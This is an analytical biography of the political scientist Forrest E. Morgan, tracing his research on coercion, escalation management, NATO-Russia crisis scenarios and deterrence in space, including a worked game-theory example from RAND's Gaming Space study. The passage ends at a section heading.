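# Forrest E. Morgan: career from Air Force officer to RAND political scientist

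## Air Force service and academic training, to 2003

Forrest E. Morgan is a political scientist and retired US Air Force officer who worked from 2003 to 2019 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. People who follow military AI policy mostly know him as the first of seven authors listed on *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's 2020 report on the ethics of the subject. The topic is unusual for him. RAND's list of his publications, *Forrest E. Morgan*, has 31 entries dated 2006 to 2020, and only one has artificial intelligence in its title. Most of the others concern conflict between states, in the air, in space or with nuclear weapons in the background. Morgan came to RAND after 27 years of military service, and he had already written two studies of what happens when one state tries to coerce another by force.

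### The posts and the degrees

According to his staff biography at Carnegie Mellon University, where he now teaches, Morgan served in the Air Force as a signals intelligence analyst and a space operations officer "in various operations and staff positions". Towards the end of his Air Force career, he worked on the strategy and policy staff at Air Force headquarters in the Pentagon and was professor of comparative military studies at the School of Advanced Air and Space Studies (SAASS), the Air Force's graduate school for strategists.

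A signals intelligence analyst studies intercepted transmissions and tries to establish who is sending them and what their pattern suggests about an opponent's forces and plans. The transmissions may be messages or signals such as radar pulses, which contain no message but reveal the equipment's type and position. Space operations officers in those years ran the Air Force's satellites and ground stations, tracked objects in orbit and watched for missile launches, though the biographies do not specify which of these jobs Morgan did.

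The author note to Morgan's *Compellence and the Strategic Culture of Imperial Japan* (2003) lists two posts that later biographies omit. He commanded a space operations detachment, a small unit that works apart from its parent organisation, and he was a staff officer at the headquarters of Air Force Space Command, which then ran the service's space units. Staff at such a headquarters prepare plans, budgets and requirements for new equipment. Officers on the Pentagon strategy staff more often draft the service's position on strategic questions and prepare its generals to defend it before civilian officials and the other services. As a professor at SAASS, Morgan taught in a field that compares the armed forces and wars of different countries.

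According to the 2003 note, Morgan studied at SAASS, then at the University of Maryland, and then returned to SAASS to teach. The author note in his *Dancing with the Bear* (2012), a paper for the French institute Ifri, lists his degrees as a master of airpower arts and sciences from SAASS and a doctorate in policy studies from Maryland. According to Air University's *SAASS 690 syllabus AY21*, a much later guide for the school's thesis writers, the school exists to develop future strategists, and its founders presumed that strategy would demand creative and critical thinking in ambiguous conditions. The school trains officers to research and argue a case, which is close to the work of RAND analysts.

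The biographies do not give Morgan's ranks, the names of his units, the bases where he served or the dates of any single post. They also do not show whether he spent all 27 years as an officer or began in the enlisted ranks, or whether he served in a war. Counting back from his move to RAND in 2003 puts his entry in the mid-1970s, but the date is not documented. The biographies give no year for his doctorate, which he must have earned between his time as a SAASS student, which ended about 1994, and his return to teach there. They do not conflict, but they share much of their wording, probably because Morgan or his employers supplied it, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. None of the posts they list is in engineering or weapons development.

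### Deterrence and compellence

Morgan's first book was a martial-arts manual, *Living the Martial Way* (1992). The rest of his early published work is about coercion, the use of threats or limited force to change another government's decisions. The economist Thomas Schelling divided coercion into two kinds in the 1960s, and Morgan's writing relies on that distinction.

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, by threatening punishment or by making success unlikely. Morgan gives an example from the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition preparing to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait feared that Saddam Hussein would use chemical weapons. Dick Cheney, the US Secretary of Defense, hinted at a nuclear response, and Saddam did not use them. Morgan writes that Saddam "presumably" held back because of the threat. He is right to hedge, because when deterrence succeeds, there is no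 event to examine, and a government that did nothing may never have meant to act. Saddam still widened the war in another way, by firing Scud missiles at Israel.

Compellence means using threats or limited force to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. The United States tried this from 1965, when it bombed North Vietnam to make the North's government stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. Theorists since Schelling have generally thought compellence harder than deterrence. A deterred government can stay where it is and deny that it ever planned to act, whereas one that yields to compellence has to reverse itself publicly, under pressure, in front of its own population.

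Compellence also makes it hard for the coercer to tell whether the pressure is working. Photographs can show bomb damage, but until enemy leaders give way, the coercer has to guess whether the campaign is changing their minds. Morgan examined this problem in his first study of coercion.

### Propaganda as a gauge of bombing

Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against North Vietnam, ran from March 1965 to the autumn of 1968. Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, calls it America's longest sustained strategic bombing campaign; together with the Linebacker campaigns of 1972, it dropped a million tons of bombs on the North. Its planners had little precedent because, as Robinson notes in *Rolling Thunder*, an article for the Royal Air Force, nobody in the 1960s had tested conventional strategic bombing as a way to coerce an enemy into negotiating.

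Morgan submitted his study, *Big Eagle, Little Dragon*, in 1994 as an 85-page thesis at the School of Advanced Airpower Studies, as SAASS was then called. Booksellers date it to 2012, the year of a paperback reprint. Air University Press' *SAASS Theses* lists a thesis among the requirements for the school's master's degree, so this is almost certainly the work that earned him the degree. Sullivan's *The Mechanism for Strategic Coercion* (1995), another thesis from the school's 1993–94 academic year, addressed the same subject, examining how strategic coercion produces its effect.

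The method came from the Second World War, when analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission studied Nazi propaganda for clues to German intentions. In 1959 the political scientist Alexander George, then at RAND, reconstructed how they had reasoned. The analyst assumes that leaders use propaganda for a purpose. He or she starts with the content and changes in it, such as a new theme or a sudden silence, and asks what the leaders could hope to gain by telling that audience that thing at that moment. The analyst then infers from the probable aim what the leaders must believe about their own situation, and from that what they may intend. False propaganda can be as informative as true propaganda if the analyst can recognise the reason for it.

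Morgan argued that American analysts might have used the same method on North Vietnam, with adjustments for differences in culture and ideology. Hanoi's leaders produced plenty of propaganda, both for the people they controlled and for outsiders they wished to influence. If the bombing had been changing their calculations, this propaganda would probably have shown some sign of it, such as language that prepared people for a compromise. But Morgan found that the propaganda of the Rolling Thunder years suggested the leaders' decisions remained insensitive to the bombing, and he took this as part of the reason the campaign failed to compel Hanoi.

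Two things weaken the inference. First, a government under bombardment has strong reasons to sound defiant whatever its members think in private, so the method has to infer doubt from indirect signs, and an absence of such signs proves little. Second, Morgan knew in 1994 how the war had ended, while an analyst in 1966 would have had to read the same texts without that knowledge. Practitioners have also had doubts about the method's foundations. People had been practising propaganda analysis for decades when an analyst from the government's foreign-broadcast monitoring service described, in the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology*, searching psychology, philosophy and semantics for the reasons it explains as much as it does.

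The thesis also bears on an old dispute about Vietnam. According to dimarcol's *Air War Vietnam*, Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who oversaw the air war, held that civilian decision makers had wasted the potential of American air power. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, judged that Rolling Thunder contributed little to President Johnson's goal of a stable, non-communist South Vietnam, partly because of Johnson's political controls on the bombing. Morgan's evidence suggests another explanation, that Hanoi's leaders did not weigh the damage as Washington assumed they would. But his evidence comes from the campaign the United States actually fought, so it cannot settle Sharp's point about how Hanoi would have responded to a heavier one.

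Later research gives Morgan some support here. Balloons to Drones' *#ResearchResources* (2021), a reading list on air power, carries the abstract of an article arguing that Hanoi believed the bombing would eventually bring massive destruction, and that the threat failed because of North Vietnamese resolve. If so, the restraints on the bombing did not fail for lack of a credible threat, and "insensitive" has a fairly exact meaning. It means that the leaders expected the destruction and thought the war in the South was worth it.

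### Imperial Japan under three threats

In his 2003 book, Morgan looks to strategic culture for part of the reason some governments resist coercion and others give in. Strategic culture is the set of inherited beliefs and habits about war and the use of force that a country's leaders share and that outlast any one government. In the usual account of coercion, leaders compare what they would lose by defying a threat with what they would lose by complying. In Morgan's framework, culture affects that comparison in three ways. It shapes how leaders perceive a threat and the motives behind it. It also shapes their strategic preferences, so that they find some responses acceptable and barely consider others. Finally, it affects the government processes through which decisions pass.

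He describes the strategic culture of imperial Japan in one chapter, then devotes a chapter to each of three attempts to compel Japan. The first is the Triple Intervention of 1895, in which Russia, Germany and France forced Japan to return the Liaotung Peninsula, which it had just won from China in the first Sino-Japanese War. The second is the oil embargo of 1941, which was meant to make Japan withdraw its military from China. Japan instead went to war with the United States that December. The third is the American effort in 1945 to force Japan to end the war, which it did in August after enormous destruction.

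Morgan concludes that culture clearly influenced the outcome in all three cases through perceptions, preferences and the workings of government. He also concludes that much Japanese behaviour that outsiders had considered irrational makes sense in light of that culture. He advises policy makers to study a state's strategic culture before trying to coerce it, because a threat that would sway their own government may not sway another.

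An obvious objection is that culture alone cannot explain why Japan yielded quickly in 1895, attacked in 1941 and surrendered late in 1945, if its culture was much the same throughout. Power and stakes seem to explain the difference without it. In 1895 Japan had just fought a war and faced three great powers over a single recent gain. In 1941 the demand threatened years of conquest in China, and Japan used up oil with every month of delay.

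Morgan's framework allows the reply that culture works more like a filter than a steady push towards defiance or surrender. Leaders with the same beliefs read different threats differently, so a stable culture can accompany varied results. This is a reasonable answer, but it only helps if the filter is described precisely enough to rule out some responses in advance. Otherwise an analyst can attribute any decision to culture after the fact. Morgan partly guards against this by describing the culture before turning to the cases, though he too knew how each case ended. Adding a second country that faced similar threats would have made the test harder. The reviewer for the library journal *Choice*, who highly recommended the book, similarly wanted further work on how universally its conclusions apply.

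Strategic cultures also change, and Japan is the standard example. Brummer and Oren (2022) describe a Japanese public that remains stubbornly opposed to a military with offensive capabilities and reach beyond its borders, and Kim (2024), in *Japan's Militarization*, classes the country's present strategic culture as antimilitarist. A planner who relied on an account of Japan's strategic culture in 1941 would badly misjudge Japan today. This does little harm to the book's historical argument, which needs continuity only from 1895 to 1945, since defeat and occupation came at the end of that period. It is a bigger problem for the book's practical advice, because anyone using strategic culture to design a threat has to know that their account of it is still current, and may learn that it is outdated only when the threat fails.

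Praeger published the book at the end of November 2003. By then Morgan had retired from the Air Force, and the author note described him as a policy analyst at RAND.

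## RAND research on escalation and crisis stability, from 2003

Morgan was a senior political scientist at RAND for 16 years. Carnegie Mellon University describes his RAND work as research on strategy and doctrine for the Air Force, the Army and other defence clients. He also held a faculty appointment at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which trains doctoral students in public policy, and by 2012 he was an adjunct professor at the University of Pittsburgh's Graduate School of Public and International Affairs.

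His main study of escalation came out of Project AIR FORCE, the RAND division that serves as the US Air Force's federally funded centre for studies and analyses. The government pays such centres for independent advice, but the Air Force sponsors the work and strongly influences what it covers. Morgan acknowledges that his team examined a war with China and left out Russia mainly because of the client's priorities that year and limited resources.

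The earliest study on RAND's list of Morgan's publications is *Striking First* (2006), which Karl Mueller wrote with him and three others. It examines preemptive and preventive attacks. A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first, and preventively when it sees no immediate threat but expects to be in a worse position if it waits. Some American officials argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the Truman and Eisenhower years, before the Soviets had built a large atomic arsenal. As Morgan later recounted from this study, at least two official assessments found that even a mass atomic attack would not stop the Soviet Army from advancing quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

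### The war games behind *Dangerous Thresholds*

From the late 1990s, more and more of the Pentagon's war games ended in uncontrolled escalation, even though the scenarios called only for limited American intervention against clearly weaker opponents. According to Morgan, analysts first blamed over-aggressive "red teams" (the players who act as the enemy) or the futuristic weapons in some scenarios. But the escalation continued with different players and scenarios. In 2004 Major General Ronald Bath, the Air Force's director of strategic planning, sponsored a game that escalated in a way that surprised both players and controllers. Bath recommended that RAND study the problem, and General John Jumper, the Air Force chief of staff, agreed.

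War games are weak evidence about real leaders, since players don't have to live with the results of the strikes they order. The team therefore also drew on Cold War theory, Chinese military writings and historical cases. It also ran two modified Delphi exercises, a method that normally collects experts' judgements in rounds so that the experts can revise them. The exercises dealt with a war between China and the United States over Taiwan and a conflict following the collapse of Pakistan's government, according to *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), Small Wars Journal's notice of the finished study.

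RAND published the study, *Dangerous Thresholds*, in 2008, with Morgan as first author and Mueller, Evan Medeiros, Kevin Pollpeter and Roger Cliff as co-authors. Thomas Schelling was one of its three reviewers. Morgan later recalled a question Schelling liked to ask his class at the University of Maryland in the mid-1990s, so he had probably been Schelling's student.

### How conflicts escalate

The RAND team counted an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict as escalation only if it crossed an "escalation threshold", meaning that at least one side would see it as a significant change. The amount of destruction does not determine whether an attack crosses a threshold. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more damage than any later air attack of the war, yet American and Japanese leaders saw the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. American submarines wrecked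 Japan's economy gradually, without any single sinking crossing a threshold.

One side can cross the other's threshold without noticing, because thresholds exist in people's minds. During NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army in 1995, planners fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at air defences in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles as a major escalation.

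Strategists often classify escalation as vertical, which makes the fighting more intense, for example through new weapons or new kinds of target, or horizontal, which spreads it to new territory. The team added political escalation, such as wider war aims or looser rules for protecting civilians. But a blockade of an enemy's homeland during a regional war might be all three at once, and a commander can't tell from the labels what to do. The team put more weight on how escalation happens and described three mechanisms.

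A government escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses a threshold. Its motive may be instrumental, where it expects the act itself to help, as Germany did when it introduced poison gas in the First World War to break the deadlock in the trenches. It may also be suggestive, where the act signals worse to come. The team's best-known example of suggestive escalation is Rolling Thunder, the campaign Morgan had studied for his master's thesis. Deterrence is the remedy in either case. The team preferred to back threats of punishment with visible defences, because an enemy who cares more about the dispute will accept more punishment and may doubt that the other side will carry out its threats.

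Inadvertent escalation happens when a government acts on purpose but does not realise that its opponent will see the act as escalation. In 1950, for example, American-led forces drove into North Korea, and China entered the war. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the threshold for Beijing was the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas, and not the approach to the Yalu River, much further north on the Chinese border, as historians had long assumed. China had tried to warn Washington, but too subtly, and did not realise that the warning had failed. Threats cannot prevent this kind of escalation, because the government causing it does not know it has a choice to make and first needs information about its opponent's thresholds.

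In accidental escalation, nobody in authority intended the act. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Hitler's decision to begin the Blitz. The remedies are training, discipline and clear rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and against whom they may use force.

These remedies interfere with one another, so a government cannot simply apply them all. Forces that stand ready to deter a deliberate attack are more likely to have accidents, and a government that tries hard to reassure its enemy may look afraid to fight. This is one reason the team wrote of managing escalation rather than controlling it, which they thought leaders could rarely do.

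The team agreed that weapons do not cause escalation by themselves, but added that faster, longer-range and more lethal forces will cross escalation thresholds sooner, a point that is also relevant to military AI. Some forces also tempt an enemy to strike because they are both valuable and exposed. The study gave the example of American satellites, which Morgan studied in his next major project.

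### Three classes of adversary

Cold War strategists had worried mostly about one opponent. The RAND team divided the opponents of the 2000s into three classes, each posing its own kind of danger.

The team feared inadvertent escalation with large nuclear powers, chiefly China. Chinese and American doctrine both called for surprise, speed and deep strikes, and neither seemed to account for how the other side would react in a war that both sides wanted to keep limited. Each side appeared to assume that it would win too quickly for the other's reaction to matter.

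New regional nuclear powers such as North Korea, and Iran if it built a weapon, would have few weapons and no confidence that these would survive an attack, so in a crisis they might feel that they had to use them before they were destroyed. New nuclear states have also tended to overrate what their weapons can do for them and to provoke their neighbours. The team advised missile defences and more explicit warnings than China would need. It also advised assurances, because an enemy leader who expects to die anyway has no reason to hold back.

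The last class, irregular opponents, comprised insurgents, terrorists and criminal networks. Deterrence works badly against people who are hard to find and reject the established order. In the cases the team examined, including Beirut and Mogadishu, states usually tried to overwhelm such enemies. They often won the battles but rarely achieved their war aims. Conventional force worked mainly when commanders used it to protect the local population.

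### Dominance, brinkmanship and threshold management

These findings were awkward for the sponsor because Air Force doctrine at the time favoured escalation dominance, the ability to escalate in ways that harm an enemy who can neither offset the harm nor escalate in return. The idea came from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who in 1965 pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, more than half of which involved nuclear weapons. A side that had the advantage on the higher rungs could deter its opponent from climbing and perhaps force a settlement.

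The RAND team found that even far stronger states seldom achieved escalation dominance against a committed enemy. The United States did so in Grenada, Panama and Haiti, where there was little risk of escalation. Trying to dominate a regional power with nuclear weapons might convince its leaders that they were fighting for survival. They could then detonate one weapon as a demonstration and keep the rest aimed at the cities of American allies. The team also objected to the image of a ladder because "you cannot fall up a ladder" and governments often escalate without meaning to. It preferred the image of a climber on a treacherous slope, with the worst outcome at the bottom. Kahn had recognized much of this himself and devoted a chapter of his book to the ladder's defects.

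Schelling's alternative was brinkmanship. He argued that two nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, and that one can exploit that interest by deliberately creating a risk that neither fully controls. The side less willing to run the risk backs down. In *Dancing with the Bear* (2012), Morgan considers this more realistic than Kahn's approach because it allows for confusion and error, and he credits Kennedy with using it skilfully in the Cuban missile crisis. But the crisis so frightened both governments that they avoided direct confrontation for the rest of the Cold War and fought through proxies. Brinkmanship also offers little guidance for a war well below the nuclear threshold, because using it means taking the conflict to the brink of nuclear war.

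Morgan's own approach, threshold management, is to keep the fighting within both sides' thresholds. A government first asks how much it and its opponent each care about the dispute, and sets its aims accordingly. It then works out where the important thresholds lie, tells the enemy about its own, threatens to respond if the enemy crosses them, and keeps its forces from crossing the enemy's thresholds. Morgan keeps Schelling's idea of limited war as tacit bargaining over limits, but drops the irreversible commitment and the threat that leaves something to chance.

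Thresholds are hard to find because they move as the fighting goes well or badly, and a government may not know its own. The RAND team doubted that American leaders could say in advance how they would respond if an enemy destroyed US satellites. Announcing a threshold is also risky, because it reveals what a government fears to lose and may suggest to the enemy that anything short of the threshold is permitted.

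### A war over Estonia

Morgan tested the approach on a war between NATO and Russia, which he thought unlikely. One of his cases is a Russian incursion into Estonia, supposedly to punish the country for mistreating its Russian-speaking citizens. NATO's stakes would be high because its promise to defend members such as Estonia would be in question. Russia's would also be high, because its leaders resented NATO's expansion to their border and cared a great deal about prestige. Morgan would have NATO warn Moscow early and clearly, but perhaps in private, so that Russian leaders could back down without humiliation.

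If Russia invaded anyway, NATO's quickest response would be air power, but using it could cross escalation thresholds. Russian air defences based inside Russia could shoot down aircraft over Estonia. NATO commanders would want to destroy those defences and the command centres behind them, and American doctrine would support this. But Russian leaders had watched Western air forces destroy several countries' defences in this way, and they might interpret the strikes as the start of a campaign against the state itself. Russia's 2010 military doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack threatened the state's existence. Its bomber crews had practised limited nuclear strikes meant to make NATO stop fighting. Estimates at the time put Russia's deployed tactical nuclear weapons at about 2,000, compared with about 200 American ones in Europe.

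Morgan advises NATO to begin with jamming and cyber attacks on the air defences. If these keep aircraft losses tolerable, NATO should not bomb Russian soil. Throughout the war, it should tell Moscow that it does not intend to take Russian territory, disable Russia's nuclear forces or threaten its leaders. NATO would accept some extra losses among its aircrews to lower the chance of a nuclear strike. Morgan presents this as a difficult decision that should rest on an analysis of how much the threshold matters to Russia.

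The most dangerous moment comes when NATO starts to win, because the losing side has the strongest reason to escalate. Morgan therefore defines victory narrowly, as stopping the aggression and restoring the prewar situation. He also wants NATO to offer a settlement that addresses some of the grievances behind the attack. He insists on "true compromise at some level", not just a way for Moscow to save face.

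Conceding anything to Russia is a lot to ask of an alliance that has just been attacked. If Russia invades Estonia, loses and still gets part of what it wanted, other governments may conclude that invasion works, and Estonia may question the value of its membership. Morgan would presumably answer that the alternative is a cornered nuclear power, and he may be right. But the concession would have to be large enough for Russia to accept without rewarding the attack, and he doesn't explain how to determine that size.

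His arguments about nuclear threats are also in tension. He argues that Washington would be unlikely to answer a threat to use tactical nuclear weapons by threatening a strategic nuclear strike, because that would risk a strategic strike in return. But a few pages later he wants NATO leaders to warn Moscow that any nuclear use would bring a catastrophic response. He concedes in his conclusion that he has not worked out how to make such threats credible while avoiding irreversible commitments, or how to reassure a government while defeating its army.

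### Forces for a crisis

Threshold management begins before fighting starts, and the choice of forces affects whether a crisis becomes a war. *Crisis Stability and Long-Range Strike* (Morgan 2013) compared how fighters, bombers and missiles contribute to crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressed to attack before the other does. US forces face competing requirements. According to DefenceTalk's *Long Range Strike*, they have to deter aggression without suggesting that an attack is imminent, and they must not be too vulnerable to surprise attack themselves.

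Fighters have short ranges, so they usually have to crowd into bases near the enemy, where they pose a threat and are exposed to attack. Bombers can wait far away, move closer as a visible warning and turn back after take-off. Ballistic missiles can't be recalled, and they arrive so quickly that the other side has little time to judge what is happening. Cruise missiles are slower, but their effect on crisis stability depends largely on where they are based and what launches them.

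Morgan, Orletsky and colleagues (2015) returned to the case for distance in *Confronting Emergent Nuclear-Armed Regional Adversaries*, which examined whether the United States could destroy a state's small nuclear arsenal at the start of a war. They concluded that the chance of success would probably never be high enough for American leaders to permit the attempt. The chance is best when a state has just acquired its first few weapons, and it shrinks considerably once the state can put them on ballistic missiles.

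The United States would therefore have to fight while the enemy kept its nuclear weapons. Morgan and colleagues thought the United States could manage escalation in some conventional wars of this kind, provided it did not threaten the enemy regime's survival or nuclear forces. They recommended research into how the Air Force could fight from bases beyond the enemy's reach. They also recommended continued work on finding, tracking and targeting enemy nuclear weapons, at least where the same capabilities served other missions. This last recommendation is in tension with the rest of the study, because an enemy has less reason to believe a promise to leave its nuclear weapons alone as the United States gets better at hunting them.

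### Russia, Ukraine and the limits of the method

Morgan and eight others wrote *Extending Russia*, a 2019 RAND study of ways to make competition with the United States more expensive for Moscow. It weighed each option's likely benefits against its costs and risks, including escalation. One option was to send more weapons to Ukraine, which was then fighting Russian-backed separatists in the east. This would raise Russia's costs, but the study cautioned that Washington would have to calibrate the aid to avoid provoking a much wider war, in which Russia's proximity would give it an advantage.

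Russia launched that wider war in February 2022. Ten years earlier, Morgan had listed Ukraine among the places where a crisis might erupt, but he also wrote that there was little danger of armed conflict between Russia and the West in the foreseeable future. NATO governments armed Ukraine but did not send their forces to fight, which is closer to the Cold War habit of avoiding direct conflict than to Morgan's plan for a limited war.

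Still, much of the debate that followed was about escalation thresholds. Western governments held back tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles for fear of Russia's reaction, then supplied them one after another. Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, and later that year the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Russia issued nuclear warnings and loosened its doctrine's conditions for using nuclear weapons, but did not use one.

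Russia may have been bluffing, in which case Western caution merely prolonged the war, or the slow pace may have given Moscow time to get used to each step. The second reading fits an observation in *Dangerous Thresholds* that a threshold loses force as crossing it becomes commonplace. Nobody can tell which reading is right, because nobody knows what would have happened if the weapons had all arrived in 2022. This is a serious problem for threshold management, which depends on telling real thresholds from advertised ones. The war does show that attacks on Russian soil do not automatically bring a nuclear response. It is weaker evidence about Morgan's Estonian case, where NATO's own air forces would be attacking the defences that protect the Russian state.

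The war in Ukraine also shows how hard it is to define victory in a way that allows compromise. In September 2022 Russia declared four Ukrainian regions part of its territory, including land its army did not hold. As the RAND team had noted, governments rarely reduce their declared war aims except under extreme pressure. Morgan's method works best when both sides have limited stakes, but Ukraine was fighting for its existence.

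Other analysts have since taken up his question about nuclear threats. Lieber and Press, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, reject the view that weak states' nuclear threats are bluffs. They point out that NATO itself worked out how a conventionally weaker side could make such threats convincing. *Escaping Paralysis*, a 2024 article on nuclear states that hesitate to fight nuclear rivals, sets out four possible answers. A state can threaten nuclear retaliation against what the enemy values most, respond conventionally and leave the next step to the enemy, build the means to limit damage in a nuclear war, or reply in kind.

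Replying in kind requires suitable weapons. The think tank AEI's *To Deter and Assure* says American planners failed to anticipate the growth of Russia's force of theatre nuclear weapons, which are meant for use within a region. Peters and Glickman (2026), in *The Nuclear Force of Necessity*, want the United States to convert existing systems into flexible theatre weapons, because its planned sea-launched nuclear cruise missile will not arrive until the 2030s. This would narrow the gap that worried Morgan in 2012, but a president still would not know whether a limited nuclear reply would end the exchange or continue it.

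Analysts also disagree about conventional strikes on China. *Strategic Attack* (2026), from the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, calls for attacks on China's military leadership, command systems and long-range forces as a necessary part of any winning campaign. Morgan's team had warned in 2008 against launching such deep strikes without first asking which Chinese thresholds they would cross. A later RAND study by Cochran, Kim and colleagues, *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold*, surveys long-range conventional weapons and decisions about how to use them. The strikes have a real military purpose, since Chinese missiles could otherwise keep hitting American bases from safety. But some of the same command systems may also serve China's nuclear forces, and Beijing would have to guess which ones the Americans were trying to destroy.

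## RAND research on deterrence in space, 2010 to 2020

Morgan had worked in space operations for the Air Force, and he returned to the subject at RAND. In *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space* (2010), he warned that stability in space might be eroding. Potential enemies knew how much American forces relied on satellites, and a growing number were acquiring ways to disable or destroy them. China had demonstrated one way in January 2007, when it hit one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile and left a large cloud of debris in orbit.

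### Why satellites tempt an enemy to strike early

US forces use satellites to communicate, navigate, guide weapons, watch the enemy, detect missile launches and forecast the weather. During the Cold War, the most important military satellites supported the nuclear forces. An attack on a missile-warning satellite could have looked like the start of a nuclear war, so both superpowers had a strong reason to avoid one. Since the Gulf War of 1991, American conventional forces have also come to depend on satellites. They need satellites more than most of their likely opponents do because they usually fight far from home, while an army defending its own region can fall back on cables, ground radio and aircraft.

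First-strike stability is the part of crisis stability that depends on the forces themselves, including whether their vulnerability gives either side a reason to strike first. Glenn Kent and David Thaler developed the concept at RAND in the 1980s for nuclear forces, and Morgan applied it to space. Satellites move in predictable orbits, are hard to defend and take a long time to replace. An enemy who expects a war gains most by attacking them at the start, before US commanders have used them to find targets and direct their forces. American leaders can foresee this, which gives them a reason to destroy the enemy's anti-satellite weapons first. A crisis could therefore become a war even if neither government wanted one.

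The temptation to attack is stronger for some satellites than for others, so Morgan set out separate thresholds of deterrence for different satellite systems and kinds of attack. Jamming ends when the attacker switches off the jammer, but a missile strike does permanent damage. An enemy might jam communications early in a crisis but wait for a full-scale war before destroying a launch-warning satellite.

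### Punishment and denial in orbit

Threats to punish attacks on satellites are hard to believe. If the United States responded by attacking enemy satellites, it would extend the war in a domain where it usually has more to lose. If it bombed a launch site on enemy territory, it might kill people in retaliation for a damaged satellite. Almost any forceful response to jamming would look excessive, and the United States might struggle to prove who was responsible. A nuclear threat can deter even when the enemy doubts it, because the punishment would be so terrible, but a war over satellites doesn't carry the same risk of catastrophe.

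Deterrence by denial works by convincing the enemy that an attack would achieve little. The United States could keep spare satellites, fit receivers that resist jamming, or use aircraft for some of the satellites' work. The enemy then needs to believe that the equipment works, but doesn't need to believe in American resolve. These measures are expensive, however, and a defence that relies on secrecy cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

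Morgan wanted to deter attacks by both increasing the harm an attacker would suffer and reducing what it would gain. According to Eric Sayers's review of *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, he rejected trying to dominate space and win a war there. He wanted Washington to say clearly which acts it would punish, partly so that the public abroad would accept the punishment as just. He also recommended "entanglements", such as building satellites with friendly countries and sharing data with them, so that an attacker would risk a conflict with several states at once. He doubted that a treaty banning anti-satellite weapons was feasible, but he criticised the Bush administration's 2006 policy of opposing any new agreement on space, because talks could at least build confidence.

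Entanglement has a drawback for the United States, since a partner that wants to stay out of a war may object to using a shared satellite to support the war. Morgan called his proposal an "empty template" and left later research to determine which measures would work and which the country could afford. Sayers thought Morgan should have said more about discouraging states from building anti-satellite weapons, and about how large groups of small satellites could reduce the benefit of an attack.

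### A game between Red and Blue

In *Gaming Space* (2018), Morgan, McLeod and colleagues filled in part of the template with a method for comparing ways to defend satellites. They did the work for the Air Force centre that develops and buys space systems and first shared it with the Air Force in 2013.

The method comes from sequential game theory, the study of contests in which opponents take turns and each tries to anticipate the other's reply. In the team's introductory example, the king of Red has the stronger army and wants the land of the queen of Blue. In an open battle, Red would score 1 and Blue −1. If Red attacked Blue's fortified positions, Red would score −1 and Blue 2. Neither attacks, because the king foresees that the queen will stay behind her defences and she foresees that she would lose if she marched out.

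In the space version, Blue is the United States and Red is an adversary. Red chooses an attack on a service that satellites provide, Blue chooses a defence, and Red looks for a way to counter it. If Red finds one that is effective and affordable, Blue moves to its next-best defence. If not, Red drops the attack and considers another.

Analysts first discard any option that is unlikely to be ready by the year they are studying. They then score the rest from 0 to 1 on three scales, which serve as the payoffs:

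- **Mission effectiveness:** for an attack, the share of Blue's capability that it would be expected to remove. For a defence, it is the share that would survive.
- **Escalation risk:** how far a move goes beyond what has already happened in the conflict. Blue adds no risk if it answers one jammer with another.
- **Political cost:** the condemnation a move would attract at home and from other countries. Every attack incurs this cost afresh, even if the enemy did the same thing first.

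The team scored an attack's effectiveness by multiplying the chance that it succeeds, the share of the target's function that it then removes, and the share of Blue's whole capability that depends on that target. In the illustrative game below, four equally busy satellites carry the communications of Blue's forces in one region, and Red can either jam one of them or destroy it with a missile. The game combines values from separate examples in *Gaming Space*. It assumes that the jammer is as likely to succeed as the missile, and that a missile hit destroys the satellite completely.

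| Red's attack | Blue's defence | Calculation | Expected loss of communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | None | 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.25 | 16.9% |
| Jammer | Jam-resistant receivers | 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.25 | 5.6% |
| Jammer | A fifth satellite | 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.20 | 13.5% |
| Missile | None | 0.75 × 1.00 × 0.25 | 18.8% |
| Missile | Moving out of the way | 0.50 × 1.00 × 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Missile | A fifth satellite | 0.75 × 1.00 × 0.20 | 15.0% |

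The missile does slightly more damage than the jammer, but its political cost is far higher, so most governments in Red's position would choose the jammer. The team's formula averages a score for breaking taboos and a score for collateral damage, then multiplies the result by how visible the attack is and how easily others can trace it. Everyone can see the missile (1.00) and tell who fired it (1.00). It scores 0.50 for breaking the taboo on war in space and 0.70 for collateral damage if its debris damages neutral satellites as well as Blue's, which gives a political cost of 0.60. The jammer scores 0.25 for breaking taboos and 0.15 for collateral damage. If only Red and Blue notice the jamming (0.50) and Red can plausibly deny it (0.50), its political cost is 0.05.

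Blue can foresee this and fits the jam-resistant receivers, which cut the loss far more than a fifth satellite would. Red might respond with a stronger jammer. If it can't build one, the only weapon it has left is the missile, which is more dangerous, and it has to choose between firing it and leaving the satellites alone. Blue's best defence against the missile still leaves an expected loss of 12.5 per cent, and moving the satellite uses fuel and may interrupt its service. A government in a dispute over minor islands would probably stop here, but one fighting for its survival might fire.

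### What the scores leave out

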